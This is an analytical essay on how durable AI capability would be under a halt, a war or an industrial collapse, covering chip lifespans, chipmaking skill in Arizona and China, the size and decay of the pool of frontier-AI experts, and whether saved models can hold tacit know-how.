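Cloud companies have kept AI chips for seven to nine years. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft retired Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and Google retired the P100 after nine. He says chip failure was not the reason in any of these cases. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and Tom's Hardware reports in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented some out under a contract that runs into 2029.

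Others expect chips to have much shorter lives. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used chips last one to three years, but it also reports that a named Google executive said Google's seven- and eight-year-old chips are still fully used. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that heat, electrical stress and obsolescence limit a chip's useful life to at most half of what company accounts assume.

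Both sides of this debate have money at stake. Companies that own chips report higher profits if they assume the chips will last longer, while investors such as Michael Burry accuse them of understating their costs. The retirement dates are better evidence than an anonymous estimate, but they show only that some chips reached that age, and cloud companies do not publish how many failed earlier.

Much of the disagreement is about obsolescence. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled in speed every 1.43 years in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that rate a new chip is about eleven times as fast as one from five years earlier, so an owner short of space or electricity may discard chips that still work. If nobody could make new chips, this reason for discarding old ones would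 disappear, and only their physical life would matter.

### How fast a stock of chips would shrink

Suppose that 9 percent of a stock of chips fails for good each year and nobody makes more. The share still working after t years is 0.91^t, which falls to one half after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years

The result depends heavily on the failure rate:

| Lost each year | Basis | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
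|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | *GATE*'s assumption, from Titan | 1.9 years | 3% | 0.1% |
| 9% | Meta's interruptions, all counted as dead chips | 7.3 years | 39% | 15% |
| 0.8% | H100s replaced at Delta | 86 years | 92% | 85% |

Chips are unlikely to last 86 years. The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, but most equipment fails more often as it ages. The bottom row's estimates for later years are therefore too optimistic. Nobody has run a large AI cluster for 20 years, so the size of the error is unknown.

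Owners could also slow the decline. If technicians could repair half of the failed chips, the permanent loss would fall to 4.5 percent a year, and half the stock would still work after about 15 years. Using each chip for half as many hours might help as much, if failures depend on hours of use. Turning chips on and off every day could undo some of the benefit, because repeated heating and cooling can loosen their connections.

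Another way is to keep spares. An owner of 100 chips could run 50 and store the rest. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, about 4.5 of the running chips would fail each year, so the spares would last about 11 years if they didn't deteriorate in storage. The number of running chips would fall to 25 after roughly 18 years. The owner would give up half the computing power at the start in return for a steady supply.

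Training a model is more demanding than running one, because one failed chip can stop the whole job. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two chip failures a week during the training of BLOOM, an open model, on 384 chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the training of a model with 65 billion parameters on 60 machines with 480 chips in total. The team kept four spare machines ready, and when a machine failed, they swapped in a spare and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

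A large stock of chips could support training for a long time. According to TechPowerUp, DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. A stock of 100,000 such chips would take 41 years to shrink to 2,048 if 9 percent were lost each year, and 11 years if 30 percent were. Other equipment might fail first, since a cluster also needs working network switches, power supplies and cooling.

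### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's plant in Arizona shows how long it takes to move chipmaking skill even when the people who have it are willing to help. The company announced the project in 2020 and sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training. But in July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said too few local workers knew how to install the equipment. He postponed production from 2024 to 2025 and planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan.

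The first fab started volume production in late 2024, more than four years after the announcement. It uses a process called N4, which TSMC had already run in Taiwan, so the company had a working example and the people who had built it. It also had plenty of money and customers waiting. Much of the four years went on construction, so that period doesn't show how long the skill took to learn. But a team that had lost access to Taiwan would have to put up the same buildings with nobody to ask for help.

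IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports that TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and is installing equipment in its second fab there. Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* reports that this fab should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first fab is contributing to profits and that equipment for the third will start arriving in September 2027. On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on a fifth phase.

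*Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes the American effort as restoring "long-lost technical expertise". This overstates the loss, because Intel never stopped making chips in the United States and TSMC is bringing in skills that thousands of its staff still use. The project is more like the rescue of the Astute submarines by American designers than the recovery of Fogbank, whose makers had almost all gone.

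### China's lithography prototype

China is trying to acquire lithography skill without ASML's help. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Jacobs recounts in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that former ASML engineers worked on it and reverse-engineered parts of the company's machines. The team also took components from older ASML equipment and from second-hand tools bought at auction. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and is part of a six-year national programme.

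Reuters's sources said the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. China's official target for that is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The mirrors are a particular weakness because the Chinese institute developing them has not matched Zeiss's precision. In a later article, Jacobs dismisses the machine as a nonfunctional patchwork. Both accounts can be right, since a machine can generate EUV light and still be unable to make chips.

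The former employees gave China more than the documents that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, but they did not bring all of ASML's knowledge. An engineer who assembled the machines in the Netherlands might not know how Cymer had stabilised the tin drops or how Zeiss had polished the mirrors. Britain's Los Alamos veterans had similar gaps in their knowledge.

By October 2026 nobody had publicly reported a chip made on the Shenzhen machine. Experts quoted in The Tribune doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. That month a separate Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, drew attention for a light source of just over 15 watts, when a commercial machine needs roughly 500. The company hopes to sell the technology in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* likens its output to that of early Western sources, which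 delivered about 10 watts in 2007 and 40 in 2013. But the start-up seems to measure power at an earlier point in the machine, where it is higher, and nobody outside the company has verified its claims.

China still has AI chips despite its difficulty with EUV. Its chipmaker SMIC has reportedly used refurbished parts to improve older ASML machines, which use a longer wavelength. TSMC made the A100 without EUV machines, and Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s. A country could therefore lose EUV lithography and still make chips good enough to train a model like GPT-3, though it would need many more of them to train a frontier model.

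### A halt, a war and a collapse

The consequences of losing chip production depend on what else is lost with it.

| | Leading-edge production halts | War destroys Taiwan's fabs | Industry collapses generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Close to the present scale for years | The same, away from the fighting | For a few users with their own electricity |
| Training | Runs as large as today's while enough chips last | Large runs, if owners can spare the chips | Small models at best |
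| New chips | Older types only | Fewer, from other countries | None until industry recovers |
| What recovery needs | Teams that have kept in practice | New fabs, packaging plants and trained staff | Almost the whole supply chain |

Some proposals for slowing AI would stop the production of training chips but leave the fabs intact. Existing chips would keep working, and most would be fairly new. Zeoli calculates that when the installed base grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of the chips in it are two years old or younger. Even if 9 percent failed each year, more than 60 percent would remain after five years. Companies could keep training models as large as today's on chips that now run models for customers. But they could not train much larger ones, so further progress would have to come mainly from better methods and data.

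Chipmaking skill would erode slowly at first during a halt, because engineers could transfer to older production lines that use many of the same techniques. If chipmakers forgot as Lockheed did, a pause of a year or two would make production less efficient without ending it. A pause of 15 years would be more like Fogbank, and the makers of EUV machines might have gone out of business by then for lack of orders.

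A war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs would cut the supply of chips much faster than it erased the skills needed to make them. ASML, Zeiss and the memory makers are in other countries, Samsung and Intel have their own EUV machines, and TSMC's Arizona staff know the N4 process. Knowledge of TSMC's newest process is most at risk, because the company does nearly all of that work in Taiwan. If its engineers escaped, they could teach others, as they have in Arizona. If many of them died, their successors could consult the machines' makers but would have to repeat much of the process tuning.

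Most AI data centres are outside Taiwan, so existing models would keep running, but new chips would be scarce for years. Arizona's first fab took more than four years with Taiwan's support, and the two packaging plants planned there would not immediately replace Taiwan's. Armies would also compete with AI companies for the remaining chips. Training could continue on existing chips, but their owners would have to choose between training new models and serving users of old ones.

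In a general industrial collapse, electricity and spare parts would run short before chips did. Older chips would then have an advantage. Tom's Hardware puts the maximum draw of an air-cooled server with eight A100 chips at 6.5 kilowatts, which a small generator could supply. Nvidia's newest racks need 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling, so survivors might be unable to run the most powerful chips even if they had them.

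A community with a few A100 servers could run a modest open model for years by taking parts from broken machines. Training would be much harder. Sixty such servers, as many as the K2 team used, would draw about 390 kilowatts. A small hydroelectric plant could supply that, but someone would also have to keep the network working and replace failed machines throughout the training.

Once those chips wore out, the survivors would have to make new ones. This is the point at which AI hardware comes closest to being uninvented. Textbooks would explain how a transistor works, and museums would have old chips to study, but a modern fab depends on thousands of suppliers whose staff learned their skills on the job. If the collapse lasted two generations, almost all of those people would be dead. Their descendants would probably start with much simpler chips, as the industry did around 1960, and would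 have to rebuild the supply chain before making anything like an A100. They would know it was possible, which might save them some of the sixty years it took the first time.

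## The people who can build frontier AI

A group with enough chips, code and data would still need people who could plan a frontier training run and keep it going. Estimates of how many such people exist vary widely because they use different criteria. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, who thought that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" had the deep expertise to train the most advanced models. Anthropic alone has about 3,000 technical staff, but Rao was counting only the people who know how to train such a model, and many more do the work under their direction.

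Dividing the talent pool into three groups helps in judging what expertise a halt would destroy. Decision-makers have chosen the design, data or size of a frontier training run, or decided what to do when one went wrong. Working engineers could join such a run and be useful within months. Potential recruits know enough mathematics and programming to learn the work but have not done it.

### How large each group is

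Decision-makers are the hardest to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but it does not say how many people do this. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the author lists of DeepSeek's first five papers. The R1 paper marked 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors, and 31 people appeared on all five papers. If 10 to 15 companies each have 18 to 31 decision-makers, the world has 180 to 465.

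This estimate agrees with Rao's impression, but it may be too low because DeepSeek is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and the calculation leaves out people who have retired or moved to universities. It could also be too high, since someone can appear on every paper without making important decisions, and one of the 31 spent part of the time labelling data. A range of 200 to 1,000 allows for these problems.

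Author lists also give an estimate of the number of working engineers. DeepSeek's V3 paper, from December 2024, credits 148 people in research and engineering, plus others who labelled data or handled business and compliance. The safety report for OpenAI's o1, from the same month, has 265 authors. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to GPT-5, released in August 2025. If 10 to 15 companies each had 150 to 480 such people, the total would be roughly 1,500 to 7,000.

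These lists can leave out engineers who kept the chips running, and they include people who could not help with a training run. DeepSeek's first paper listed 53 people from its business, compliance, design and data-labelling teams separately from its authors, and 40 of those 53 were listed as authors on later papers.

Headcounts give a higher estimate. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The technical share was 56 percent, or about 3,000 people, according to the company's study of its workforce, summarised in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report relayed in The Indian Express'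 *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the same share of OpenAI's staff were technical, it would have had about 2,500 technical employees in March.

Adding Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies would probably bring the total above 10,000. But many technical employees build apps or internal tools and have never worked on a training run, so the number of working engineers is probably between 2,000 and 10,000.

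Far more people could be recruited, and several hundred thousand is a reasonable guess. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, draws well over 10,000 people a year, but not everyone in the field attends. The Economist cautions that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field, because Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. A 2019 survey by the Canadian entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné found about 22,400 people who had published at leading AI conferences the year before, and about 36,500 who described themselves as AI specialists on LinkedIn. The field has grown greatly since then, and neither count includes the many physicists, statisticians and programmers who could learn the work.

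### How the skill spreads

People take their skill with them when they change jobs. Anthropic began in February 2021 when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with six colleagues, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Amodei had previously worked at Google. Anthropic later hired Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI. All eight people who introduced the transformer had left Google by 2023, several to found their own companies.

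Companies that gain researchers this way can soon lose them. Meta set up a "superintelligence lab" in 2025 with researchers recruited from its rivals, and by June 2026 OpenAI had hired one of the lab's leaders (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). Researchers also move between companies in China. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people who worked on all five of DeepSeek's early papers, later joined the phone maker Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models.

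Know-how can also spread without anyone moving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions gossip between researchers and the reconstruction of methods from public information. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Trade-secret cases show what knowledge companies try to keep from spreading. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. Both cases concern explicit knowledge in files, which a court can order someone to return, but a court cannot order an engineer to forget which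 experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, also does not enforce most contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

Researchers take their skills with them when they move between countries. Half the people on a leaked list of researchers at Meta's new laboratory came from China, according to The Economist. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) calculates that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This criterion is broad enough to include someone born in France who has spent a whole career in California. The paper uses this figure to argue that other countries could "call home" enough talent to build frontier models. If the United States alone halted AI work, many of its researchers could continue it in their home countries.

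### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek is a test of how much a new company depends on people from established ones. If engineers could learn to train a frontier model only by working beside someone who had done it, DeepSeek would have needed staff from companies such as OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Zegart and Johnston looked up DeepSeek's authors in OpenAlex, a database that collects the institutions researchers name on their papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had one for just a single year. Most of the American institutions were universities. One author had a link to Google, and none had links to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

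In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, the same researchers covered seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers had hardly changed, at 53.5 percent. Of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, however, only ten had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with American affiliations were the most cited. Foreign training may therefore have helped DeepSeek, even though most of its staff had none.

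OpenAlex contains errors that exaggerate the staff's foreign experience. It links DeepSeek's authors to a children's hospital and several drug companies, which suggests that some of them were confused with other people of the same name. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known to have studied and built his business in China. The data also miss some foreign experience, since a job that led to no publication may not appear. The list of American institutions leaves out American companies' laboratories abroad, such as Microsoft Research in Britain, where Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, had an affiliation.

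Even allowing for these errors, DeepSeek did not need a large group of veterans from the leading American laboratories. Its engineers learned largely by training their own models, from one with 67 billion parameters in January 2024 to V3, with 671 billion, that December. However, the median author had published 24 works, and Zegart and Johnston reject the popular view that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff.

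DeepSeek's engineers also had other companies' papers and o1's answers to study. Their success shows that trained researchers can acquire the remaining judgment by practice while the field is thriving. After a long halt, a team would have the same papers but might have no working model to compare with its own and no recent experience training smaller ones.

### How long newcomers take to become productive

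Companies do not publish how long new staff take to become useful, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, according to The Information. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82 percent of its staff had joined within the previous 21 months. Yet its models remained among the best. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judges that Opus 5.5, released that September, was clearly the best model available. Anthropic could hardly have grown this fast if new engineers took five years to become useful, as new weapons designers did.

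Most of these recruits were already experienced. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, as its teams rely more on Claude to write code and find bugs. The company's growth therefore shows that good engineers and researchers can adapt quickly to a new employer, but not how long a student would take to reach their level.

People from other fields can also move into AI. OpenAI has run a six-month residency for researchers and engineers who had not worked on AI. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist who consulted for OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, where he now directs scientific research.

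Decision-makers probably take longer to train, because they learn from large runs and each company can afford only a few. If someone had to follow four such runs from planning to release, and each took six months, the apprenticeship would last two years. Companies could shorten it by letting people practise on small models, but some problems appear only when thousands of chips work together.

The following training times are rough judgments based on this evidence, and they assume that the industry is still operating.

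| Group | Rough number in 2026 | Time to train a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 200 to 1,000 | Two to five years, starting from a working engineer |
| Working engineers | 2,000 to 10,000 | Months for an experienced researcher or programmer, a year or two for a new graduate |
| Potential recruits | Several hundred thousand | A university education in a technical subject |

A company that lost half its engineers could therefore probably replace them within a year or two if it still had people to teach the newcomers and models for them to work on. A worldwide halt would eventually take away both the teachers and the models.

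### The pool after a complete halt

Suppose every frontier training run stopped, along with all other work that exercises the same skills, and nobody new learned them. The pool starts with 10,000 experts, at the top of the range for working engineers. Each year 4 percent of them die, retire or become unavailable for some other reason, and those who remain lose 15 percent of the skill they have left. After t years the effective pool, measured in fully skilled experts, is

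E(t) = 10,000 × (0.96 × 0.85)^t = 10,000 × 0.816^t

The pool would halve every 3.4 years, leaving about 1,300 after ten years and about 20 after thirty. After 21 years, the world would have less expertise than the 148 researchers and engineers who worked on DeepSeek-V3.

All three inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Each row of this table changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Effective pool after 10 years | After 30 years |
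|---|---|---|
| 10,000 experts, 4% leave, 15% of skill fades | 1,310 | 22 |
| No skill fades | 6,650 | 2,940 |
| 30% of skill fades each year | 190 | Less than one |
| 10% leave each year | 690 | 3 |
| 1,000 experts at the start | 130 | 2 |
| Total loss as fast as at Lockheed | 75 | Less than one |
| Adjacent work keeps up half the skill | 3,980 | 1,480 |
| The same, and adjacent fields replace everyone who leaves | 5,650 | 5,010 |

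The rate at which skill fades matters most over long periods and is the least certain input. Individuals may lose skill more slowly than Lockheed did, because its losses included the skills of workers who left. Much of what AI researchers know today loses value because someone finds a better method, and a halt would largely stop this. But if computers and programming languages kept changing, experts would return to unfamiliar tools.

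The figure of 20 experts after thirty years adds up the remaining skill of many people. About 2,900 of the original 10,000 would still be available, each with less than 1 percent of their former skill. If they all remembered the same few simple things, together they would know far less than 20 experts. But they might remember different things, and many would probably relearn the work faster than a beginner. The equation leaves out relearning, so it estimates only the skill available on the day work resumes.

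A constant 4 percent is also unrealistic because retirement depends on age. If everyone in the pool were between 25 and 45 when work stopped, they would all reach 65 between twenty and forty years later. The equation would then overstate early departures and understate later ones.

Wealth could lead some of these people to retire early. According to CNN figures relayed by Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, few people leave Anthropic, but about 2,800 of its employees hold shares worth more than $10 million. Many of them could afford to stop working if a halt made their jobs less interesting. But they would remember their work for a while, and a government that wanted to resume training could try to hire them.

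Doubling the initial pool to 20,000 experts would offset only another 3.4 years of decline. Continued recruitment matters much more. If a secret programme trained 100 new experts a year, the effective pool would never fall below 100/(1 − 0.816), or about 540, however long the official halt lasted.

### What a halt would have to cover

The table's last two rows show how much the loss of skill depends on stopping related work too. Both are based on the assumption that half the skill needed for a frontier run stays fresh through use in other work, while the other half fades by 15 percent a year. Software companies would still need engineers who can divide a calculation among thousands of machines. Statisticians would go on cleaning data and designing experiments, and researchers might still train small models to read medical scans or forecast the weather.

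In that case the effective pool would be about 1,480 after thirty years instead of 22. If these fields also replaced everyone who left, the pool would never fall below 5,000. It could not start a frontier run at once, because the half of the skill that nobody had practised might include the judgment needed to plan one. Counting two half-skilled people as one expert also overstates the pool when both lack the same half. Still, a new programme could recruit from a large group with much of the necessary training, as nuclear programmes did when they hired scientists from civilian laboratories.

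A halt that covered only the largest models would therefore let most working engineers keep their skills. Decision-makers would lose more skill, since nobody would be planning runs of that size. If the world has 500 decision-makers and their skill declines at the rate in the first row, after ten years their combined skill would equal that of about 65 decision-makers today.

To erase the rest, governments would have to stop people from training small models too. That would be hard to enforce because training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs less than $100. It would also mean giving up many uses of AI that have nothing to do with the dangers of frontier models. Most proposals for a halt would not go that far, so frontier skill would weaken, but people would keep the basic skills needed to rebuild it.

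### Comparison with nuclear weapons designers

In the first row of the table, AI's effective pool would take about 24 years to shrink to about eighty people, the peak number of experienced weapons designers in the United States.

AI's decision-makers learn much as the designers do. Both have to judge how far to trust calculations or small experiments before committing to an expensive test, and they improve by seeing the results. Neither can practice much at full scale without a great deal of money and equipment.

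The analogy is much weaker for working engineers. Weapons designers worked at secure sites for a few governments, on a product that nobody else could legally make. AI engineers work for competing companies in several countries, change employers often and use many skills that ordinary software companies also need. A government could end most weapons design by closing its own laboratories, but an AI engineer whose laboratory closed could be doing much of the same work elsewhere within weeks.

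It is also easier to start learning AI than weapons design. A physicist who wanted to learn weapons design needed a security clearance and years of work beside a senior designer, whereas a newcomer to AI can start training a language model immediately with public code and a rented chip. That person would still be far from ready to lead a frontier run, but DeepSeek's history suggests that a well-funded group of such people, with good scientific training, can reach that level in a few years.

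## AI systems as holders of know-how

A stored AI model can provide at least some help in designing another, because it can explain how people build AI, write much of the code and run experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not have to consider this possibility, since a stored warhead cannot help anyone design another one. Their argument that judgment disappears with its practitioners is weaker for AI if a saved model can do some of the practitioners' work or train their successors.

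### What a model can do for a team without experts

Suppose again that everyone who had trained a frontier model was gone. A team of able programmers has the published papers, some working chips and a copy of a capable open model. The simplest use of the model is as a teacher. A paper covers only the questions its authors thought of, but the programmers can show the model their own code and error messages and ask what went wrong. This is closer to the help Collins's laser builders got when they telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser.

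The model's answers would still depend on what people had written down before its training ended. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to the laser for an example. Builders working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its lead too long for the laser to work. Those who had learned from a successful group mounted it above the electrode, even if they didn't know why this mattered. A model trained on the early papers would probably have led builders to put the capacitor on the bench too. Similarly, an open model saved today could teach much of what AI developers have published, but little of what they have kept to themselves.

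Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure does not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic came closer to measuring that in September 2026, when it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also has many experts who can spot a bad result, so a team of beginners should expect less from the same model.

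An independent test found that agents were much better at engineering than at research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but the results suggest that a model could replace many of a lost team's engineers before it could replace the team's decision-makers.

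Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models, however, and might disappear along with the companies that own them. There is less evidence about open models. The best is probably the 33.7 percent score on PaperBench by a system that Chen, Chen and colleagues built on GLM-5. The software that turns a model into an agent would be easy to save, but it may matter less than the model. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of scientific tasks in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5 percent. Software may matter more for some tasks, since better software helped solve CORE-Bench Hard.

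The team would have to supply several things itself:

| Task | What a saved model could supply | What the team would need |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Explanations and exercises | Time to practise |
| Writing code | Most of the code | Tests, and someone who notices when plausible code is wrong |
| Debugging | Likely causes of a fault | Records of the run, and trial runs to check the diagnosis |
| Running experiments | Many small runs with little supervision | More chips, and a measurable goal |
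| Choosing what to try | Suggestions based on published work | Judgment about which ones deserve an expensive run |

Running many copies of a model would help less with the last task than one might expect, because many of them would try the same thing. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models, some with open weights, from four providers to propose and interpret hypotheses in two natural sciences. The models converged on similar ideas, perhaps because developers train them towards answers that human raters prefer. In the arithmetic of rediscovery, each of 300 researchers had a separate chance of success, but a thousand copies of one model would have far fewer than a thousand separate chances.

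### Whether models hold tacit knowledge

If a model's weights contained some of the experts' tacit knowledge, anyone could copy that knowledge by copying the weights. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether weights can contain such knowledge, partly because they mean different things by "tacit".

The philosopher Martin Davies set out a test for neural networks in 1990. He was looking for something between a rule that a programmer has written into a database and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. A network has tacit knowledge of a rule, on his account, if it meets three conditions:

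1. Its inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences do.
2. A single internal mechanism produces all the answers that the rule covers.
3. The inputs that the rule covers share some feature that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies argued that neural networks fail the third condition. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". The two patterns have no common feature that would guarantee that the same mechanism handles both.

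In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) replies that the shared feature need not be identical every time. Modern language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs down the same path.

Her evidence comes from an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered facts inside GPT-J, an early open model. They found a place in the network that seemed to store the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed the weights there so that the model gave the location as Rome. If GPT-J had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, the edit should have affected only one of them. Instead, edits of this kind usually changed the answers to rephrased questions too, and left most unrelated answers alone. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of a common mechanism.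 She notes that the edits did not always work cleanly. She also notes that another team got about the same results by editing other parts of the network, so the method may not show where a fact is stored.

This is a reasonable answer to Davies, but it shows little about expert judgment. The location of the Eiffel Tower is printed in guidebooks, so it is explicit knowledge in the sense that matters for uninvention. The experiment shows that a network can store a fact in a form nobody can read off the weights, but not that it can store an experienced engineer's knowledge of when to stop a training run.

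Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the physicists all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they thought this line of argument was outdated. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Language models learn from writing and are not part of those conversations. A model might pick up similar criteria from the statistics of published text, but Collins and Thorne think such criteria would also rule out every radical new idea.

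AI researchers make the same kind of choice when they decide which of thousands of papers to test. But much of their conversation is already in writing, in chat messages and comments on one another's code, and Collins and Thorne count messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of speech. A model trained on a company's internal messages might therefore contain some of its researchers' unpublished judgment. Such a model would be more likely than others to contain the laboratory's tacit knowledge, but the company would probably keep it private, so it would be among the models least likely to survive if the laboratory closed.

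Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon learn from speech, but they think models would need more than recordings to become experts. Human experts train in a set order. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacked the general physics education that they had all had first.

They also claim that models seem to get cleverer because people have written down more answers. This is harder to accept for subjects in which a computer can check the results. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which language models write mathematical proofs and a program checks every step. It solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which had no published solutions for it to copy. Chuma and colleagues argue that such systems choose where to search using preferences that are stored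 in their weights and that no one can put into words. They are promoting a rival kind of computer memory, but this observation does not depend on it.

Training with a checker also resembles how weapons designers acquired their judgment, because a model rewarded for correct answers learns from the results of many attempts. This works best where checking is fast. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker responds within seconds, while making a new battery material can take months and the result still needs interpretation. AI research is somewhere in between. A small training run can give a clear score within hours, so a model could practise on thousands of them, but it would have as few chances to learn from frontier runs as human decision-makers do.

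In a larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn judgments that people struggle to explain. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had judged in real life, such as research papers that a conference had accepted or rejected and software changes that a project had adopted or refused. They used several methods to find written criteria that predicted these judgments, then compared the criteria's predictions with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which they trained directly on the texts and judgments.

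The trained model did better than the written criteria in every field. The criteria could account for at least 85 percent of the predictable part of people's preferences in programming and mathematics overall, but for less in peer review. The gap tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judging, as Collins's idea of knowledge held by a community would suggest. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap; they do not claim that it consists of tacit knowledge.

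The method of capturing knowledge may matter more to a team trying to preserve its skill than what that knowledge is called. The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook was trying to turn his judgment into rules. Someone in his position today could record thousands of decisions and train a model on them. The record would have to include the failures that papers leave out. Bisht and colleagues describe a model that was trained on failed chemical reactions from laboratory notebooks and then predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. Logbooks such as Meta's for OPT-175B could provide a similar record for AI, though few developers have published one.

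### What people stop learning

A model that does the experts' work can also keep people from becoming experts. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of Python tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio as fast as possible. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

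According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The difference was largest on the questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check code that a model has written. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of its members spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. InfoQ calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so general programming experience did not protect people from learning less about the new tool.

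Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then left the work to it | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
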